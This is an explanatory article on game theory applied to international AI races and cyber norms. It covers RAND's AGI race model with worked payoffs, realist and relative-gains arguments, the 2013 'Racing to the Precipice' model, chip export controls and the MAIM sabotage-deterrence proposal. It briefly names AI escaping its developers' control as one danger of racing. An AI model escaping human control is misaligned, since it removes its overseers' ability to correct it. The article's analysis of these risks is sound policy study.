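# The Prisoner's Dilemma in International Cooperation on AI and Cyber Threats

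## The prisoner's dilemma and how it models rivalry between states

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game, a mathematical model of a situation where each player's result depends on what the other chooses. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Philosophers and economists use it to study cooperation, and scholars of international relations took it up during the Cold War to explain arms races and broken agreements. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) and cyberspace, where two governments may both gain from restraint while each fears that the other will defect. Whether the game fits depends on how the governments rank the possible outcomes. A modest change in that ranking produces a different game, where a measure that would have helped in the first can be useless.

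### The game and its origin

In the usual story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. They can prove a minor charge against both but need a confession to prove the major one. If one suspect confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both confess, both get a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both get a light one. Each suspect therefore does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If the other stays silent, confessing brings freedom instead of a light sentence, and if the other confesses, it brings a moderate sentence instead of a very heavy one. So both confess, and both spend longer in prison than if they had stayed silent.

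In the language of game theory, the silent suspect cooperates and the confessing one defects. Between states, to cooperate is to keep to a restraint that benefits all if all keep it, and to defect is to break it for one's own gain. Four letters stand for the payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects alone. R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, to each when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

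T > R > P > S.

Because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, defecting is a dominant strategy, meaning it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The dilemma arises because R exceeds P, so both players end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument for a single play depends only on the order of the payoffs, and each player has to know only its own. The two players need not be equals or value the outcomes on a common scale. Letting one player move first does not help. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who imagined two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would profit from the other's help,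 but the one who would have to help first expects nothing in return, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. A treaty that required one state to disarm a year before the other would have the same weakness.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that had hired mathematicians to study military strategy. They wanted to know whether real people end up at a Nash equilibrium. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) describes their experiment, in which two players played the same game a hundred times for pennies. If both had always defected, as the equilibrium required, one would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. The pair whose play Flood reported in detail earned 40 and 65 cents, well above the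 equilibrium but well short of full cooperation. One pair proves little, but later experimenters have found the same pattern many times.

Flood and Dresher read the result as evidence against the equilibrium theory. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, disagreed. He argued that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game in which each can react to the other's earlier moves, and that a single round would have gone differently. His objection matters for states because they expect to keep dealing with one another, and it is the basis of the case for cooperation through repeated play.

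Albert Tucker, another mathematician, invented the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. The story appears in his unpublished notes of May 1950, which Rasmusen (2005) lists under the title "A Two-Person Dilemma". Many histories also credit Tucker with the name "prisoner's dilemma", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its earliest appearance in print to a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

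### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

Reordering the four payoffs gives other games, three of which come up constantly in work on relations between states.

| Game | Order of payoffs | What each player wants to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect, whatever the other does |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Cooperate if the other cooperates, defect if the other defects |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defect if the other gives way, give way if the other will not |
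| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect, and prefer that both do so |

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Hunters surround a stag and will all eat well if everyone stays in place, but if any of them leaves to catch a rabbit, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others will go after a rabbit, because the worst result is to be the only one who stays. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which all cooperate and one in which all defect, and the outcome depends on whether the players trust each other. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. Each hopes the other will swerve, but swerving alone is better than a collision, so the driver who can convince the other that he won't swerve has the advantage. In deadlock, a player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so there is no basis for an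 agreement to cooperate.

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) thought that political scientists used the prisoner's dilemma too readily. He repeated Harrison Wagner's advice that analysts of a conflict should consider deadlock, in which both sides prefer conflict to cooperation, before puzzling over why a shared interest went unrealised. If Washington and Moscow both preferred an arms race to arms control, Oye wrote, conflict was inevitable and talk of cooperation was meaningless. The advice is hard to follow because mutual defection looks much the same from outside whether two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, are in a stag hunt and mistrust each other, or are in deadlock and simply want to compete. To tell which, an observer has to know how each government ranks outcomes that have not happened.

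*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models behave in strategic situations, illustrates how one AI risk can fit several games. To build it, the researchers had a language model decide which of six standard games could describe each of 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks. The model found real strategic interaction between several actors in 604 entries and matched each of those to three games on average. The deliberately generous instructions explain part of the overlap, but few of the risks had a single obvious game. The researchers themselves pair races to build more capable systems with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt.

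### Why the game suits states

Unlike companies, which can sue over a broken contract, states have no court with the power to make them keep their agreements. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from this absence of an international sovereign. A policy that would benefit everyone if others cooperated may bring disaster if they do not, and a government that knows this will protect itself. Even a sincere promise has limited value, because leaders cannot bind their successors and a state content with the present order may later turn against it.

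Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that ranks outcomes much as a game theorist would. Britain was considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum recommended building. It omitted the case in which neither side built, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. The omission also leaves unclear which game Britain was in. If Britain preferred building alone to having no railways at all, it faced a prisoner's dilemma. If it preferred that neither side build, it was in a stag hunt, and a credible Russian assurance not to build would have been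 enough to make holding back Britain's better choice.

States can reach this position without any wish to attack. In Jervis's account of the security dilemma, many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony. Other states had to take this into account whatever Britain intended. Similarly, a government that collects knowledge of software flaws to secure its own networks can also use it to break into a rival's.

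Writers often confuse the security dilemma with the prisoner's dilemma. The security dilemma describes how a state's defensive steps alarm other states, which may result in the particular order of payoffs that defines a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis analysed the security dilemma both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, similarly argues that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma only when the payoffs meet the conditions for one.

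Payoffs can also change, and much of Jervis's article is about what changes them. Cooperation becomes more likely when R or S rises, when T or P falls, and when each side has better reason to expect the other to cooperate. He gives most weight to S, the payoff from being exploited. A state that can survive being cheated does not have to defect out of fear. It can wait to see what the other side does and respond, which turns a simultaneous choice into a sequence of moves. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let a troublemaker on the Continent reveal its intentions before acting. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not, since by then it would already have been in grave danger. American officials similarly disagreed about how bad S would be when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet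 lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

Making mutual defection worse for both sides does not reliably produce cooperation. If its payoff, P, becomes the worst outcome for both, the game becomes chicken, and a state may exploit the shared fear of that outcome by threatening to defect anyway. Where each side is willing to cooperate as long as the other does, Jervis expected inspection to help by relieving immediate worries and warning of coming dangers, though even perfect inspection cannot guarantee what a state will want later.

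### What counts as cooperating and defecting

Applying the game to AI and cyberspace requires defining its two moves. RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give the most explicit definition for AI in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They contrast a baseline strategy with an accelerated one, meaning faster development that gives less priority to reducing risk. Sharing reports of accidents and dangerous behaviour is also a cooperative move. A state that reports an incident reveals something about its own systems, while every other developer gets the warning.

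The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015), a panel set up to study threats to information security, produced the closest thing to an agreed list of norms for states in cyberspace. It recommended that states not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, and that they encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an intruder can use to enter a system. These norms are voluntary and non-binding, as the UN Open-Ended Working Group (2021) restated, but the General Assembly agreed by consensus to be guided by them.

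| Domain | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | Develop more slowly or test more thoroughly; share reports of incidents | Speed up at the expense of risk reduction; conceal incidents |
| Cyberspace | Disclose software flaws so that their makers can repair them; spare civilian infrastructure | Keep flaws secret for spying or attack; damage civilian infrastructure |

Real conduct does not always divide neatly into cooperation and defection. American officials weigh case by case whether to disclose a flaw or restrict knowledge of it, under a procedure that the White House made public in 2017, so the same government may cooperate over one flaw and defect over the next. The experts' norm on infrastructure concerns damage and impairment. Read literally, it does not cover a state that breaks into a power company's network and then waits, though the country that finds the intruder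 is unlikely to see it that way. In AI, a government that moves faster by buying more chips, while testing as carefully as before, is not accelerating in the RAND sense, but its rival may regard any gain in speed as a breach.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners know what confessing means, but states can disagree about what counts as breaking an agreement. Oye pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union held markedly different views of what would violate the terms of détente, their relaxation of tension in the 1970s. Two governments may each believe that they have kept an agreement and that the other has broken it. If they retaliate, as the theory of repeated games recommends, they can destroy an arrangement that both wanted to keep.

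### A model of the race to AGI

The RAND researchers expressed the AI version in simple algebra. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Two countries choose once, simultaneously, between the baseline and the accelerated strategy. Exactly one of them develops AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B. Both payoffs are positive, and A is normally larger. The difference, A − B, measures the first-mover advantage, which is what a state gains by reaching a decisive technology before its rival.

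If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both incur a loss c, which represents the dangers that haste adds for everyone, including AI that escapes its developers' control, AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers.

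These variables determine the four payoffs. For instance, a country that accelerates alone receives A with probability 1 − x and B with probability x, and c is subtracted in either case. Abraham and colleagues assign no values to the variables, so this example uses A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, and compares a low value of c with a higher one.

| Payoff | Formula | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (accelerate alone) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
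| R (both hold back) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| P (both accelerate) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |
| S (hold back alone) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Take a country whose rival holds back. Its gain from accelerating is T − R, which simplifies to

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 per cent, and finishing first is worth 8 more than finishing second. The expected gain, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is therefore 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, from which the country must subtract c. Mutual restraint is worth c more than mutual acceleration, so both countries prefer it as long as c is positive. If the expected gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the payoff from accelerating alone (T) falls below the payoff from mutual restraint (R), and the game is a stag hunt, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game. With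 c = 1, the payoffs are 6.6 for accelerating alone, 6 for mutual restraint, 5 for mutual acceleration and 3.4 for restraint alone, so each country accelerates whatever it expects of the other. With c = 3, accelerating alone yields 4.6 against 6 for mutual restraint, so neither country wants to accelerate if it expects the other to hold back.

If a country's rival accelerates, the country gains P − S, or (0.5 − x)(A − B), by accelerating too. This gain does not depend on c, because the rival's decision has already exposed both countries to the danger. Holding back would only lower the country's chance of finishing first. In this model, a country therefore always does better by racing when its rival races, however great the danger. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in the stag hunt too, so two countries that both prefer restraint can still end up racing because neither trusts the other.

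Restraint is the better choice for a country that puts the probability of its rival holding back above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 1.6/3, or about 53 per cent, when c = 3, and 20 per cent when c = 8. When c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the threshold is 160 per cent, so no amount of trust is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related test for a player who has no idea what the other will do and treats both moves as equally likely. Such a player should defect if T + P is greater than R + S. When c = 3, these sums are 7.6 and 7.4, so even at three times the original danger, a government with no information about its rival would narrowly prefer to race.

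The inequality also shows that a prisoner's dilemma between two countries can become a stag hunt if the danger grows and both believe it has, or if the prize for winning shrinks. Suppose c stays at 1 but the leader agrees to share the benefits of AGI, so that B rises from 2 to 6. The gain from accelerating alone falls to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the cost, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Raising x from 0.3 to 0.4 has the same effect, because accelerating then gives less of a lead. The countries would still need assurance after any of these changes, so Abraham and colleagues stress ways for each to verify what the other is doing.

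### Limits of the model

Abraham and colleagues call their model mathematically neutral, and they list its simplifications. The algebra favors neither racing nor restraint, but its assumptions are choices, and several of them determine which game the model produces.

The symmetric model assumes that the two countries are equal. Suppose instead that one country expects a 70 per cent chance of winning an all-out race, perhaps because it has more computing power, but only an even chance if both go slowly. With c = 1, mutual acceleration is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 6.6 to it, against 6 for mutual restraint. That country is in deadlock and has no reason to want an agreement, whatever its rival prefers. The symmetric model excludes this case because with equal odds and a positive c, both countries must prefer restraint. Wagner's advice to consider deadlock first is therefore particularly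 relevant here.

The model also assumes that the two countries share the same beliefs about every quantity, including the danger, c. If one government instead estimates c at 1 and the other at 3, the less worried one accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried one would hold back if its rival did too, but it can foresee that its rival will accelerate, and its best reply is to do the same. One government's low estimate of the danger is enough to produce a race, so persuading only one government that AGI is dangerous achieves little in this setting. The difference between their estimates matters all the more because c is an estimate about a technology that does not yet exist, and governments may have private information about it.

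In the model, both countries incur c whenever either accelerates, even if the cautious one finishes first. One could argue instead that the danger comes only from the system that finishes first, so both countries avoid c if the cautious one wins. Under that rule, and with the same A, B and x, any c above about 5.3 would make holding back the better choice even against a racing rival. The conclusion that a country must race if its rival does therefore depends partly on how the model assigns the danger, and it becomes weaker as the danger grows.

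Governments in the model also direct their companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries set the strategy and can always speed up by moving resources away from risk reduction, although they acknowledge that firms and researchers run overlapping races of their own. But a government that signs an agreement to slow down may be unable to make its developers comply, or may not know what they are doing. Its rival would then see defection even though the government had not intended it.

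The timing is also artificial, because AGI is certain to arrive and each country chooses only once, though the researchers also built a version in which the choice recurs until AGI appears. Finally, each payoff measures only what a country gains for itself. A government that cares mainly about its lead over the other would rank the same four outcomes differently, and a danger that falls equally on both sides may not deter it.

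## The view that states will defect and must rely on strength

Realists, the scholars of international relations who put power and survival first, expect governments to defect in such a race. They argue that a prudent government relies on its own strength because there is no authority above states, a condition they call anarchy. On AI, they advise governments to assume that the rival will accelerate and to stay ahead of it. Many American officials, investors and AI executives now give the same advice, usually without referring to realist theory.

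### The case for staying ahead

Kenneth Waltz gave realism its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states want at least to survive, and that each has to see to its own safety because nobody will rescue a state that misjudges its neighbours. Even when a bargain would benefit everyone, an insecure state has to ask "Who will gain more?", since a partner that gains twice as much may use the difference to damage or destroy it. A government with no aggressive aims will still think this way if it is unsure what its partner will do with the extra power.

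*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects recent American statements of the view before arguing against it. The White House, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay on the coming decade of AI reportedly influenced Washington policy circles, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz considers Chinese global dominance in AI the technology's greatest single risk. A congressional commission on China recommended in 2024 that Congress set up a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

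The argument behind these statements is that AGI may be feasible soon, and that whoever controls it while rivals do not may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. An authoritarian state could use that advantage to make its rule permanent. If such a state is already racing to build AGI, or soon will be, holding back would let it win. Slowing down may also improve safety less than it seems to, because researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to control them. And if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could widen quickly.

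The RAND model supports part of this view, since a country that holds back alone will probably finish second and still faces the danger its rival creates. Realists add that the loss may be irreversible. *Theory of International Politics* argues that great powers that fall behind can usually recover by imitating the leader, but a state that has lost to a rival with complete military superiority may never get the chance.

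*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, argues that time may not help either. Overfishing begins as a prisoner's dilemma, but as fish stocks shrink, cheating gains a country less and the fishing nations come to prefer restraint. AGI is not depleted by use, and the first state to reach it may win for good, which would leave no later round in which to punish a cheat. Outsiders also cannot easily see how far ahead a state is or how careless it is being. The main objection, which the essay acknowledges, is that a state that loses control of what it builds wins nothing. If both sides thought this likely, the game would become a stag hunt.

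The case for racing therefore depends largely on whether finishing second is fatal, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. On a hypothetical scale of AI capability, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. States that are behind can also catch up by training their systems on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about the second or third level of a five-level security scale, on which only the top level withstands the most capable states. If they are right, the advantage of finishing first is smaller and less durable than advocates of racing suppose. But a government cannot be sure of that in advance, and the advocates can reply that it should not risk its independence on a guess.

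The two philosophers also revise the payoffs of the race. They suggest that, on the racing view, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They argue that mutual racing is so dangerous that its payoff should be 1. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma because 1 is still more than 0, and they say they are unsure whether a country that is certain its rival will race should race too. Their better argument is that no country can be certain of this, and that its own conduct affects what the rival does, so a government that races because it expects a race helps to cause one.

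### Why a promise may not hold

Realists would answer that a rival's promise to hold back is unreliable even when it is sincere. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff to keep the peace, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. In a commitment problem like this one, both sides prefer some bargain to fighting, but at least one will have reason to break it. Better information would not help the gunslingers, because they already know each other's motives and those motives never change. Repeated dealings would not help either, because a gunslinger killed in the first round cannot retaliate in the next.

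Fearon shows that two states can peacefully divide a disputed prize only if their combined costs of war are at least as large as the advantage of striking first. Each state's share must be worth at least as much to it as attacking would be. Suppose that state A wins a war 70 per cent of the time if it attacks and 40 per cent if it waits for B to attack, and that war costs each side a tenth of the prize. A then expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the prize from attacking, and B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. They would need 60 and 50 per cent to stay at peace, so no division satisfies both. If war cost each side a fifth of the prize instead, A would need 50 per cent and B 40, and they could settle.

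He doubted that this often causes wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but he found no sign that they thought one side would attack regardless of what the diplomats settled. More plausibly, the advantage of striking first narrows the range of workable bargains and makes other disputes harder to resolve.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to superintelligence, AI far better than people at most or all of the thinking that matters to economies and armies. Governments can ordinarily punish a state for breaking a treaty by withdrawing trade or military cooperation, but they could not punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. The essay considers it more likely than not that a country that built superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage, and it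 could then abandon any promise it had made beforehand. Its rivals might therefore prefer to attack before that happens, even though all sides would be better off if the winner could bind itself to share the benefits.

A promise to share the benefits of AGI can turn the RAND model's prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but only if the loser believes that the winner will still share them once nobody can force it to. A country that expects the winner to keep everything will race as before. This doubt is a serious problem for sharing as a remedy, but less so for benefits that countries exchange before anyone has won, such as access to each other's systems during development.

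### Relative gains

The RAND payoffs include only what a country gains for itself. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected to this assumption in the work of liberal institutionalists, scholars who believe international institutions can help states cooperate. He held that states also care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with a rival. A state may turn down an arrangement that would make it much better off if it expects its partner to gain more.

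Suppose that each country values an outcome at its own payoff minus k times its rival's. When k is zero, it ignores the rival. When k is 0.5, it would give up half a unit of its own to deprive the rival of one. Take the RAND payoffs with c = 3, where the game is a stag hunt. Mutual restraint gives both countries 6, so each now values it at 6 − 6k. Accelerating alone gives a country 4.6 and its rival 1.4, so it is worth 4.6 − 1.4k. A country whose rival holds back will accelerate if

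4.6 − 1.4k > 6 − 6k,

which simplifies to 4.6k > 1.4, or k > 0.30. Above that value the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, although the danger is as great as before and both countries know it.

| k | T (accelerate alone) | R (both hold back) | P (both accelerate) | S (hold back alone) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 1.4 | Stag hunt |
| 0.2 | 4.32 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.48 | Stag hunt |
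| 0.5 | 3.9 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | −3 | −1.5 | −5.5 | Deadlock |

Even below the threshold, concern about relative gains means a country needs more trust in its rival before it holds back. When k is 0.2, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same, compared with 53 per cent when k is zero.

A greater danger raises the threshold. For these values of A, B and x, the threshold equals (c − 1.6)/(c + 1.6), so when c is 8, k has to exceed 0.67 before the game stops being a stag hunt. But the threshold is always below 1. A country that minds its rival's gain as much as it values its own (k = 1) will therefore race however terrible the consequences, because a disaster that harms both sides equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. If k is greater than 1, the country prefers mutual acceleration to mutual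 restraint, so it has no reason to negotiate restraint.

Grieco's own formula, as set out in *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992), differs slightly. A state's utility is its own payoff minus a coefficient times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own. With the same numbers, a country would accelerate against a restrained rival once this coefficient exceeded about 0.44. But it would prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration whatever the coefficient, because both outcomes give the two sides equal payoffs and nothing is subtracted. Deadlock in the table therefore requires a government that wants its rival to suffer as an end in itself, which is more than Grieco's realism assumes.

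Lieshout accepts the basic tenets of realism but thinks Grieco is too pessimistic, mainly because Grieco leaves out what happens if there is no agreement. A state that hates to see an ally gain more from an alliance may still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. Rivals might likewise cooperate on AI if they both feared losing control of it more than they feared each other.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains matters most when there are only two states, and that it has much less effect if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. When there are more states, two that cooperate may both gain on the others, while a state that refuses every unequal bargain falls behind those that accept them. This is a good reply to realism about trade among many countries, but a weaker one about AI if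 only the United States and China can build the most capable systems, because Snidal agrees with the realists about the two-state case.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell asked why states care about relative gains. He modelled states that want only to do well themselves but may later fight. When they would lose little enough by fighting that war is a real option, a partner's larger gain now becomes a threat later, and cooperation collapses. When they would lose too much to consider fighting, the same states cooperate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, concludes from this that the old debate mistook an effect for a cause. It argues that realists and their critics assumed different preferences and then argued as if they disagreed about behaviour, when they needed to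 explain how much states care about relative gains.

In Powell's account, k rises when a state can turn a lead into conquest or coercion and falls when it cannot, so it is not part of a government's character. Nobody has measured k for Washington or Beijing, and its size depends on whether a lead in AI would be militarily decisive. Secure nuclear forces should keep k low, since a country that can still retaliate has less to fear from a richer neighbour. AI that could find and disable those forces would raise it.

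### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. In it, n teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build AI. Each has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by being less careful.

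Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The three researchers thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), and if μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

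More teams therefore mean more danger. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which would happen half the time with one rival but only a fifth of the time with four. With more rivals, every team has less to lose by taking risks.

The effect of knowledge is more surprising. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
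|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by being reckless. When all the teams know one another's skill, the best one wins, but it cuts its safety if the second is close behind. Teams that know neither their own skill nor their rivals' have neither of these reasons to take risks. Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case. With five teams that lack this knowledge, halving enmity reduces the probability of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent.

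But adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first. And when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can damage the trust that an agreement needs. So the model is not a good argument for governments to hide their progress from each other, especially if they hope to negotiate.

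The model does lend some support to staying ahead. When everyone's skill is known, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to complete safety. A team with a large lead can be careful and still win, and since only the winner's precautions count, they protect everybody. Aschenbrenner makes the same point about the United States, which could give up part of a healthy lead to improve safety if it had one. But the model assigns leads by chance, so no team has to race to get one. A country that gives up caution to get ahead may have no margin left to use for safety.

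Later researchers gave the competitors more choices. Abraham and colleagues observe that the 2013 model leaves out what makes players invest in the race at all. Their own model weighs the prize for finishing first against the shared danger. They also list other work on what can make competitors cooperate. Han and colleagues (2021) studied rewards, punishments and sanctions, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied the cost of computing power, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied what the competitors know. In these models, policy can alter a race by changing the payoffs or the information competitors have.

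### Export controls and allied coalitions

Advocates of strength want to give their own side an advantage in the race, mainly through export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The month before, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

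Export controls are attractive because they require no promise from the rival. Developers need very large numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable models, and only a few companies, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, can make the chips or the machines that produce them. A government can count chips and stop shipments, which it cannot do with ideas. Controls can also give it something to trade later, if it is willing to lift them.

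Effective controls can make a rival more interested in an agreement and the leading country that imposes them less interested. Suppose that controls raise the leader's chance of winning an all-out race from 50 to 70 per cent but leave a slow race even. With c = 3, mutual acceleration is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 3 = 4.6 to the leader and 1.4 to its rival, compared with 3 to each without controls. Mutual restraint is still worth 6 to each, so the rival gains more from an agreement than before and the leader gains less. With c = 1, the same advantage puts the leader in deadlock, and it no longer wants an agreement.

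Export controls may also confirm a rival's fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the decision to race makes it a priority both to avoid slowing one's own development and to slow the competitor's. A Chinese official who sees the United States trying to slow China's development has good grounds for suspecting that it won't slow its own. Washington may want the extra time for safety, but a ban on chip sales doesn't show this, because the ban would look the same if Washington wanted only to win. Limiting its own developers as well would be more convincing, though it would also reduce the American lead.

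China has responded to the controls by trying harder to make its own chips. It set up its first state fund for the semiconductor industry in 2014, before the controls, and its third, with 344 billion yuan, in 2024. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. He has an obvious interest in selling, but if he is right, the controls give the United States a larger lead now and less influence later. That makes sense only if the next few years are decisive. Stolen models and better algorithms would also erode the lead, because the country behind would need fewer chips.

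No country can make export controls work alone. Some of the essential chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, and both governments imposed their own export restrictions in 2023. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a broader coalition in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Democracies would secure their supply chains, develop AI quickly and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported them.

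A coalition has its own cooperation problem. Every member gains if all of them withhold the equipment, but each loses sales by doing so and would profit if it alone kept selling. Allies can manage this more easily than rivals, partly because they fear each other less and have other favours to exchange. The coalition's effect on the race itself is harder to judge. In the 2013 model, merging teams usually lowers the danger, but when nobody knows anyone's skill, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. In that case, two blocs at enmity 1 are as dangerous as four separate countries at enmity 0.5, so a coalition of democracies that halved the number of teams would not improve safety if it also doubled the enmity between them.

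### Deterrence and mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that cannot be sure of staying ahead may instead try to keep its rivals from getting too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under what they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, any state that bids aggressively for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

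Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that the major powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are hard to hide and hard to protect. They want governments to make it more stable by telling each other what would provoke a response, placing AI facilities away from cities and accepting some inspection. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, since China would notice it and respond. Others who rely on strength want the United States to win outright, whereas MAIM is meant to prevent any country from winning, including one's own.

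In the game, the threat works by lowering T, the payoff for racing alone. When c = 1, accelerating alone is worth 6.6 and mutual restraint is worth 6. If a country whose bid fails gets 5, the same as if both had raced, its expected payoff from a bid falls below 6 once the chance of failure exceeds 0.6/1.6, or about 38 per cent. A threat can therefore be quite unreliable and still turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. This calculation leaves out the losses both countries would suffer from retaliation and any war that follows.

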